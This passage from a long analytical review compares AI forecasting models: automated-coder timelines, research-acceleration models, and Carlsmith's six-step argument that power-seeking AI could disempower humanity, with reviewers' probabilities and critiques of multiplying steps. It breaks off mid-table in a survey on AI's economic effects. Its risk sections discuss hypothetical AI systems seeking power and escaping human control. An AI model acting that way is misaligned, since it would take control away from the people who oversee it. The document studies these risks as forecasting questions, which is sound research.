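Lifland and Kokotajlo both use the AI Futures Model but enter different parameter values. In April 2026 the most important differences were these.

| Parameter or result | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | 4 months | 4.5 months |
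| 80% time horizon an automated coder needs | 1 year | 125 years |
| How quickly AI improves at research taste | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Automated coder, with median parameter values | June 2028 | November 2029 |

In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland swapped these inputs one at a time. Giving Kokotajlo's version Lifland's doubling time moves the forecast for the automated coder from June to October 2028. Also using Lifland's required horizon moves it to December 2029, a month later than Lifland's own result. These two inputs account for the whole 17-month gap between the forecasts, and the other parameter differences roughly cancel out.

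Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree 125-fold about the required horizon, but this makes a difference of only 14 months in the model. Going from a horizon of 1 year to 125 years takes about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. In the model they take less than half as long, because each doubling is faster than the last and AI increasingly helps with the research. Both forecasters accept this structural assumption of accelerating progress, which reduces the effect of their disagreement about the horizon parameter. If progress didn't accelerate, that disagreement would matter much more.

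In December 2025, Kokotajlo tested the assumption by replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one and keeping everything else the same. This delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034, a much larger effect than swapping all of Kokotajlo's parameter values for Lifland's had in April. However, an exponential curve with the faster doubling time seen in recent data, about four months, gave a date of 2030, so changing one parameter could undo most of the effect of changing the curve.

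In the model's sensitivity analysis, the speed of progress in research taste has by far the largest effect on what happens after coding is automated. Research taste is the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. With Kokotajlo's numbers, going from an automated coder to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) takes a year. Changing only the research-taste parameter to Lifland's value lengthens this to 1.75 years.

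Both forecasters then adjusted the results for what the model leaves out. In December 2025 Lifland moved the median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model may contain mistakes and a shortage of training data could slow progress. Lifland also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 but gave more probability to both very early and very late dates.

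These adjustments accounted for more of their disagreement than the parameters did. Their medians were about a year apart within the model and about two and a half years apart after the adjustments. A sensitivity analysis can't include an allowance for unknown faults, which is neither a parameter nor a structure because it stands in for equations that nobody has written.

Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction for the period after automation. The model gave a 43% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years, and Lifland raised this to 60% because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

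### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians for an automated coder earlier by a year and a half or more. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, though the December post had given mid-2032 for Lifland. Almost all the reasons concerned inputs. METR had released a new version of its task set, several new AI models had stayed on the faster trend, and both forecasters lowered their estimate of the doubling time, which had been 5.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one after seeing how well Claude Opus 4.6 could program.

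Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon. One is the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, is **coding uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of the uplift model has three parameters. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

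The current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated the 1.04 from a METR study as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at 4 in an April survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, an automated coder arrives after about 44 months if the uplift is 1.04 and after about 13 months if it is 4. Better measurement could settle this disagreement quite soon, unlike the one about whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one year or 125 years.

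All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But they are much less independent than three separate models would be. Each method only sets the level of effective compute at which AI can do all the coding, and the rest of each forecast comes from the same equations. The same few people also chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

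Overall, the forecasts were slightly earlier than in April. A third forecaster on the team thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

The update also cleared up an ambiguity in the question. Earlier material implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, such as governments slowing AI down, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. The group now forecasts what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. People who expect strong regulation can therefore accept these dates and still expect the milestones to arrive much later.

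### The pace after automation

The same models also forecast how AI will progress once it does the research itself. Better AI does better research, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. The stronger effect determines whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last.

In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the AI Futures Project's newer model, each takes 1.2 times as long in the median case if only research taste improves. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months at a ratio of 0.7 and about 13 years at 1.2. The models differ by less than this because the newer one also includes growth in computing power and further progress in coding.

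The group attributes the slower result mainly to a new framework, and also says that most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the new equations include that estimate as a separate parameter, and the group then lowered it using historical data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range of ability. The uncertainty is still large. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they do so at least as quickly as in AI 2027.

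In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought that disputes about how to model this period mattered more than evidence about parameter values. The April and later 2026 updates mostly concerned the date of the automated coder, for which new data arrive every few months. One structural change affected the later period by adding the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from better software, which makes very fast progress less likely.

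### Computing power and researchers

Even an unlimited number of AI researchers might have to wait for experiments to finish if computing power is scarce. To test this, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on AI companies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. If the value is well above 1, extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is near 0, they would add almost nothing unless computing power also grew.

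Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity depended on what they counted as the input. It was 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used for research. When they counted experiments at the scale of the leading models instead, it was −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same figures from one company can support both estimates. Suppose computing power becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' pay, and the company responds by using six times as much of it per researcher. This implies an elasticity of about 2.6, since 2<sup>2.6</sup> is about 6. But if the leading models have also become six times as large, the company can run only as many full-scale experiments per researcher as before, and each costs three times as much relative to pay. Measured in experiments, the company hasn't changed its mix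 of inputs in response to the higher price, so the elasticity is zero.

The elasticity is a parameter, but its estimated value depends on a structural choice about how to measure what research needs. Total computing power is the better measure if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models, but if researchers have to test their ideas at full scale, the number of large experiments is better. More data on budgets and staff wouldn't show which is true. A company could learn more by giving some research teams much less computing power than others and comparing what they discover.

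### Efficiency and capability

Many models of AI research combine all research effort into a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could replace any brilliant researcher. Tadepalli's model of self-sustaining acceleration, used earlier to illustrate Sobol indices, instead separates two kinds of progress. **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do. **Efficiency** is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency.

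Neither is enough without the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Progress accelerates only if both of these ratios are above 1:

$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R}\qquad\qquad r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The first compares the growth of efficiency, *g<sub>ν</sub>*, with the growth of research effort, *g<sub>R</sub>*. The second does the same for capability, which Tadepalli infers from the growth of METR's time horizon, *g<sub>h</sub>*. Only the share *s* of that growth comes from better software, and the rest comes from more computing power. The number *k* describes how work is distributed between short and long tasks. When *k* has its baseline value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

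| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of variance from this input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, *g<sub>ν</sub>* | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research effort, *g<sub>R</sub>* | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths, *k* | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity between research tasks, *σ* | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth, *s* | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
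| Growth of the time horizon, *g<sub>h</sub>* | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

(The growth rates are in logarithms, so 0.92 means that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year.)

At the baseline values, the capability ratio is 3.45 and the efficiency ratio is only 1.07. In the simulations, both exceed 1 in 49% of draws. Efficiency alone is too slow in another 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. The acceleration never happens in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the input ranges only cover the published evidence.

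The time horizon largely determines the date of an automated coder in the AI 2027 model, because that date depends directly on how fast the horizon grows. The horizon contributes almost nothing to Tadepalli's result, which depends on whether capability grows fast *enough*. Capability usually exceeds that threshold easily. The capability estimate has a weak basis, though, because Tadepalli fits the baseline value of *k* to only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks of one hour or more lowers *k* to 0.52, but the capability ratio would still be about 1.4 with the other inputs at their baselines.

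The efficiency estimate has a more serious problem. Tadepalli averages four published growth rates, giving half the weight to the one that most directly measures the cost of running AI. Three are between 0.92 and 1.17, but the fourth is 0.09 because it counts only training improvements that work equally well at any scale. Dividing by the baseline growth of research effort gives ratios from 1.07 to 1.36 for the first three and 0.1 for the fourth.

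The simulation mostly leaves out this disagreement. Tadepalli sets the width of the distribution by averaging each source's uncertainty about its own estimate, much as Gillingham and colleagues averaged their economists' uncertainty. This average doesn't include the differences between sources, so the simulation almost never draws a value near 0.09. If each draw used one source, chosen according to its weight, about a sixth of the draws would have efficiency growth far too slow for an acceleration.

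The highest value in the range for growth in research effort, 1.15, comes from counting experimental computing power as part of that effort, although the model has no term for experiments. Combined with baseline efficiency growth, this value lowers the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.80. A structural choice about what to count as research is therefore enough to change a slow acceleration into a slowdown, but it appears in the table as ordinary uncertainty about a growth rate.

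By comparison, separating capability from efficiency has a modest effect. Efficiency alone is fast enough in 56% of draws, and requiring capability to be fast enough as well lowers this to 49%. Choosing Whitfill and Wu's higher elasticity would also have little effect. With any *σ* of 1 or more, the capability condition always holds, so the share would return to 56%.

Tadepalli's model also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some of the research tasks. It treats an AI with better research taste than any person only as more efficient at the tasks involved. Its equations have no separate parameter for research taste, which is the most important parameter for this period in the AI Futures Model. Lifland and Kokotajlo could compare their views by swapping two numbers, but comparing their model with Tadepalli's would first require an equation that relates research taste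 to efficiency.

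## Step-by-step models of catastrophic risk

Lifland and Kokotajlo have also put their own numbers into a model built by Carlsmith. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to an AI catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The reviewers' overall estimates, collected in Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), range from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

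Nearly all the reviewers answered within the same structure, so their disagreement shows up as different parameter values and is easy to locate. But several also disagreed with the structure, and some of that disagreement affected the values they chose.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Every event in the argument has to happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

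| Short name | Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
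| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one that starts when someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

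Carlsmith's low-end and high-end estimates for all six premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this doesn't give new numbers for the premises. Doubling the probability of disempowerment to 80% would be enough to produce this increase without changing any other premise. Carlsmith had told one reviewer that this premise might need revising, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage may be quite likely to lose control completely.

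### The reviewers' numbers

In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their medians. The table shows these medians and the reviewers' answers, in percent. The product column is the product of the six answers, and the last column is each person's overall estimate.

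| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | Over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
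| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | No answer | At most 1.7 | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
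| Anonymous 2 | Over 99 | 50 | No answer | Over 80 | Far below 1 | Far below 0.1 | – | Below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

Carlsmith's formula is a product, like Acemoglu's, so logarithms can again split a gap into shares. None of the reviewers published such a breakdown, but it follows from their numbers. The next table compares Kokotajlo with three reviewers who gave low estimates. (Some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

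| Share of the gap from Kokotajlo, in logarithms | Garfinkel | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Incentives | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Alignment difficulty | 34% | 14% | 46% |
| High-impact failures | 13% | 7% | 8% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Catastrophe | 6% | 15% | 0% |
| **Ratio of the two products** | **108** | **84** | **About 2 million** |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment together account for 49% of Aschenbrenner's gap from Kokotajlo and for more than half of the other two gaps. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner have almost the same total estimates but disagree with Kokotajlo for different reasons. Garfinkel thinks it may be easy in practice to select AI systems that don't seek power. Aschenbrenner accepts Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty but expects people to regain control of misbehaving systems, with help from cybersecurity,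 control over computing power and other AIs. Proof that alignment is hard would therefore raise Garfinkel's estimate much more than Aschenbrenner's.

Timelines account for a fifth to a quarter of each gap, and that part of the disagreement is being resolved as time passes. If everyone assumed that someone will build APS systems by 2070, Kokotajlo's product would still be 42 times Garfinkel's and 27 times Aschenbrenner's.

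Thorstad's numbers probably reflect a disagreement about structure. Carlsmith's argument depends on **instrumental convergence**, the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to want power because it helps them reach those goals. Thorstad's review asked for a more positive argument for this idea. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough for Carlsmith's argument. Someone who rejects a model's central mechanism can still fill in its parameters, but only by making one or two of them tiny. In the table, this looks like a 750-fold disagreement with Kokotajlo over how hard alignment is.

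Wallace suspected that nobody will be able to build APS systems without first understanding AI's goals and motivations. If so, the timelines premise is connected to alignment difficulty, because people who could build APS systems would probably also know how to align them. Wallace could partly express this view by assigning a low probability to alignment difficulty, but Carlsmith's list has no premise about what people need to understand before they can build such systems.

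The product of the superforecasters' medians is twice Carlsmith's for the first three premises and about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's for the last three. The superforecasters seem to expect powerful, hard-to-align AI but also expect people to cope with it. Some of the difference comes from the last premise, where the superforecasters' median is 40% and Carlsmith's figure is 95%. Carlsmith considers that premise largely a question of philosophy and ethics rather than forecasting.

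### The objection to multiplying steps

Nate Soares, who gave the highest overall estimate, thinks Carlsmith's method produces answers that are much too low. He argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to put each step near 50%. Six steps at 50% give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. This error is known as the **multi-stage fallacy**.

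The multiplication itself is valid. The probability that a series of events all happen is always the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_6)=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_6\mid A_1,\dots,A_5)$$

Later steps in these models are hard to estimate because each probability must assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose five things must go wrong to cause a catastrophe, and governments and companies will turn out to be either careless or competent, with equal probability. Each thing has a 90% chance of going wrong if they are careless and a 10% chance if they are competent. Taken separately, each step has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the five gives 3%. But the true probability is about 30%, because all five go wrong 59% of the time if governments and companies are careless. A forecaster who learns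 that the first thing has gone wrong should suspect carelessness, so the correct probabilities for the five steps, each given the earlier ones, are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%.

Soares also objects that a catastrophe can happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith agrees that this makes the 5% a lower bound.

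Soares also tried both versions of the argument and got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, despite watching for the problem. Carlsmith's own three-step version again gives 5%, from probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. This is weak evidence against the objection because Carlsmith chose the numbers to be consistent across the versions.

Carlsmith also restated the argument positively, as a list of reasons humanity will be fine, and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Soares pointed out that this doesn't help, because the catastrophe still needs every premise to hold, and humanity avoids it if any one fails. Listing what humanity needs in order to survive can lead to the opposite conclusion. Soares's example requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is good at it. Moderate-looking probabilities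 of 50%, 75% and 60% then give humanity only a 22.5% chance of survival. Avoiding extreme probabilities can therefore make catastrophe look unlikely or likely, depending on whether the modeller lists conditions that must all hold for catastrophe or for survival.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should get a very low probability, and merging the steps would hide this. Where a common cause connects the steps, Carlsmith would make that cause a separate premise. But the difficulty of alignment doesn't seem to depend much on when AGI arrives or how well society responds, so Carlsmith doubts that these steps are as strongly correlated as Soares thinks. Carlsmith also doubts that more than half the risk comes from routes that the premises don't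 cover. There is also some chance of surviving without all three items on the survival list, and a forecaster has to include it.

(Kokotajlo shared the worry about many-step arguments, which probably helps explain an overall estimate of 65% when the six answers multiply to 44%. Such an adjustment stands outside the model, like Lifland's allowance for unknown faults in the AI Futures Model.)

Other critics also object to the structure. Lifland's *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the report should ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how humanity could avoid one. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing may systematically lower everyone's estimates. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a different model, in which disaster happens only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi argues that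 someone with no evidence either way should give disaster a higher probability than they might first suggest, because of how the layers relate to one another.

The evidence on whether people make this mistake is mixed. The superforecasters' median overall estimate is 1%, while their medians for the premises multiply to only 0.2%. This looks like the effect Soares describes, but it could also arise because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. Suppose three forecasters assign two steps probabilities of 10% and 10%, 20% and 90%, and 90% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and these medians multiply to 4%, but the forecasters' overall probabilities are 1%, 18% and 18%, so their median is 18%.

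### Spreading out each probability

Forecasters also disagree about how to summarize a range of estimates. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Bates, who posts online as Froolow, argues that the typical result of such a model is much lower than its average. Bates surveyed 42 people from the community that discusses AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey adapted Carlsmith's premises, dropped the 2070 deadline and added a question to separate AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately misuse. Respondents' direct estimates of the risk roughly matched the product of their steps, which is evidence against the multi-stage fallacy, at least in this group.

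Bates first used a single average for each step and got a risk of 18.7%, assuming that someone builds AGI. To simulate the spread of opinion, Bates then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The result was below 3% in about half of the simulations and at least 50% in about one in twenty. The geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a risk of 1.6%.

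The typical result is lower than the product of the average probabilities because a low probability reduces a product by more than a high one raises it. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, for an average of 60%. Multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%. In the most common case, three steps are low and three are high, which gives 2.0%. The results range from 0.07% to 53%, and their average is still 4.7% because the few high results offset the many low ones.

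Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world but have a small chance of living in a very dangerous one. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what could justify using a geometric mean over possible worlds as a probability. Another thought it a good default, with some exceptions, for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people. But combining people's forecasts is a different task from averaging over worlds. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the overall probability of catastrophe is about 5%, while the geometric mean is 1%. Someone buying insurance should use the 5% figure. So the 1.6% describes a typical simulation and shouldn't replace the average as an estimate of the risk.

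Picking each answer from a different person creates another problem, because it removes any tendency for the same person to give high answers throughout. Ten of Carlsmith's reviewers have a number for every premise in the table, and multiplying each reviewer's answers together gives an average of 17%. Shuffling the answers between these reviewers would lower the average to about 8%.

In Bates's survey, self-described experts gave higher estimates of the risk than other respondents, and almost all of the difference came from one step. Non-experts put the chance that people could correct or contain a misbehaving AI at about 50%, while experts put it at about 25%. This step is close to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, which also explains much of the gap between his reviewers.

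The method depends on multiplying the probabilities of the steps, and Bates says the results hold only under quite specific structural assumptions. Bates later relaxed one of these assumptions by allowing researchers to solve alignment either before or after dangerous AI arrives, which lowered the estimated risk by about a third.

### Drawing each expert's own diagram

Carlsmith's reviewers could all have explained themselves better if they had been free to choose their own premises. Molly Hickman (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, proposes a way of doing this that Hickman developed with Rajashree Agrawal. An expert starts with a rough probability for the main question, *U*, say 10%. The expert then names something that would change that probability, *C*, and estimates three numbers: the probability of *C*, the probability of *U* if *C* happens, and the probability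 of *U* if it doesn't. Together these imply a new probability for *U*:

$$P(U)=P(C)\,P(U\mid C)+P(\text{not }C)\,P(U\mid\text{not }C)$$

If the three answers are 20%, 45% and 5%, the result is 0.09 + 0.04, or 13%. The expert may decide this is a better estimate than the original 10%. Asking what would change the probability of *C*, and then repeating the question for each new factor, gradually builds a diagram of the expert's reasoning.

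Two experts can then compare diagrams. One diagram may include a consideration the other expert never thought of. One expert might use a single factor, such as institutional competence, where the other makes a separate estimate for each kind of crisis. Hickman and Agrawal suggest that each expert also put their own probabilities into the other's diagram.

This is the swapping method from climate and growth models, applied to reasoning that nobody had written down before. If Kokotajlo filled in a diagram that Garfinkel had drawn and reached something close to Garfinkel's answer, the structure would explain most of their disagreement. If Kokotajlo's answer stayed high, the numbers would explain more of it. The comparison works only if people answer each question honestly instead of adjusting the numbers until they get the total they already believe. (The Forecasting Research Institute, which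 organises studies of expert forecasts, instead gave sceptical and concerned forecasters a common set of questions, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the most informative ones differed between the groups.)

A large diagram contains too many questions to discuss, so Hickman and Agrawal rank them by **mutual information**, which measures how much the answer to one question is expected to reduce uncertainty about another:

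$$I(U;C)=\sum_{c}P(c)\sum_{u}P(u\mid c)\,\log_2\frac{P(u\mid c)}{P(u)}$$

Here *c* covers both possible answers to the smaller question, and *u* covers both possible answers to the main one. The score is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is zero if the smaller question has no bearing on *U*. If *U* and *C* each have a probability of 50%, and *U* has a probability of 80% with *C* and 20% without it, the score is 0.28 bits. (Hickman's published code gives 0.084 for the same numbers because it uses base-10 logarithms, although it labels the result as bits. The ranking of questions doesn't change.)

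The next table applies the formula to three invented questions for the expert whose probability of *U* is 13%.

| Question | *P*(*C*) | *P*(*U*) if yes | *P*(*U*) if no | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely enough to matter, with a large effect | 20% | 45% | 5% | 0.130 |
| Dramatic but very unlikely | 1% | 90% | 12.2% | 0.022 |
| Evenly balanced, with a small effect | 50% | 16% | 10% | 0.006 |

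The dramatic question would change the expert's mind the most if the answer were yes, but it scores much lower than the top question because the answer will almost certainly be no. A high score means only that one expert expects to learn something from the answer. Two experts may not move closer together when they learn the answer, since they may disagree about what it implies.

Hickman and Agrawal have tested the scoring once, in a small session at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the participants wrote smaller questions to help answer a difficult one, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half made the forecasts needed to score them. A version of GPT-3.5 that Hickman and Agrawal had trained for the task also wrote questions, and these scored higher on average than the human ones. The judges didn't know which questions the model had written.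 The scores measured how informative the questions were, not whether exchanging diagrams helps experts find out why they disagree.

### Choosing a structure for risk models

Professional risk modellers face the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, mainly about people misusing AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Modellers have to choose which causes to include and how to connect them before they estimate any numbers, and they find these choices hard to change afterwards. They have no agreed way to choose between the available kinds of diagram. When two teams use different kinds for the same danger, their results are hard to compare.

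The workshop also supports part of Soares's objection. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at avoiding detection. But modelling these connections takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters. Five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Carlsmith's six premises would need 15 correlations. Jackson and colleagues add that estimating the correlations can introduce so much new uncertainty that they aren't worth including.

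Participants largely agreed that the field should keep several models with different structures instead of trying to build one that everyone accepts. People can be more confident in the models if their results are similar, and any differences show which structural assumptions matter most. Two models might also give different estimates of the size of a risk but rank the possible safety measures in the same order, and a government may need only that ranking.

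The workshop gave much less guidance on how to get those structures from experts. Its discussion of expert elicitation covers who should supply the estimates (specialists, superforecasters or AI models playing experts) and how to turn their judgments into parameters. In the scenario-based method that Jackson and colleagues review, the modellers lay out the chain of events and then ask experts for the probabilities, much as Open Philanthropy did with Carlsmith's premises.

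## A survey that separates AI progress from its economic effects

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts about a chain of two steps, much shorter than Carlsmith's: how far AI will have progressed by the end of 2030, and what will happen to the US economy if AI gets that far. With separate answers for each step, the researchers could test whether growth forecasts differ because experts expect different AI progress or because they expect the same progress to have different economic effects.

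In 2025, Tom Cunningham, the economist who listed growth forecasts from 0.07 to 30 points a year, claimed that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, and much less over how quickly firms would adopt it or how easily it could replace human labor. Karger and colleagues tested this claim and came to the opposite conclusion.

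### The scenarios and the forecasts

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Twenty-seven of the AI experts work for companies that build or apply leading AI models, and 25 work for policy research organisations. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

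Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each would best match reality overall.

| Scenario | Research | Freelance software jobs AI can do | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Half of those that take an experienced person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
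| Moderate | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Almost all of those that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Years of research take months or days | All of them, better than any freelancer | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The other groups gave the rapid scenario similar average probabilities: 12.6% for superforecasters, 16.1% for AI experts and 18.1% for the public.

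Respondents then forecast several economic outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario in turn. The table gives their median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, in percent.

| | 2025–2029, overall | With slow AI | With rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | With slow AI | With rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
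| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

The economists' overall growth forecast for 2025–2029 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, but just slightly above recent growth of 2.4%. With rapid AI progress, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast. That is a big difference, but no group's median growth forecast is close to the 18% or 30% a year in models of full automation.

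Economists also expect a fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025, and their median forecast for 2050 is 58.3% overall and 55.0% if AI progresses rapidly.

### The four-part decomposition

For the main outcomes, respondents gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues fitted probability distributions to each person's answers. They combined the fitted distributions with the person's probability of rapid progress to infer that person's forecast if progress is slow or moderate. They then pooled all the distributions and applied the law of total variance twice to split the spread by scenario and by forecaster.

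Let *Y* be the outcome, *I* the forecaster, and *R* whether the rapid scenario happens. The total variance is then

$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{Var}(Y)={}&\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid R,I)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R,I]\mid R)\bigr]\\&+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R]\mid I)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R]\mid I]\bigr)\end{aligned}$$

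The paper's appendix illustrates this with two invented forecasters.

| | Probability of rapid AI | Expected growth with rapid AI | Expected growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold forecaster | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
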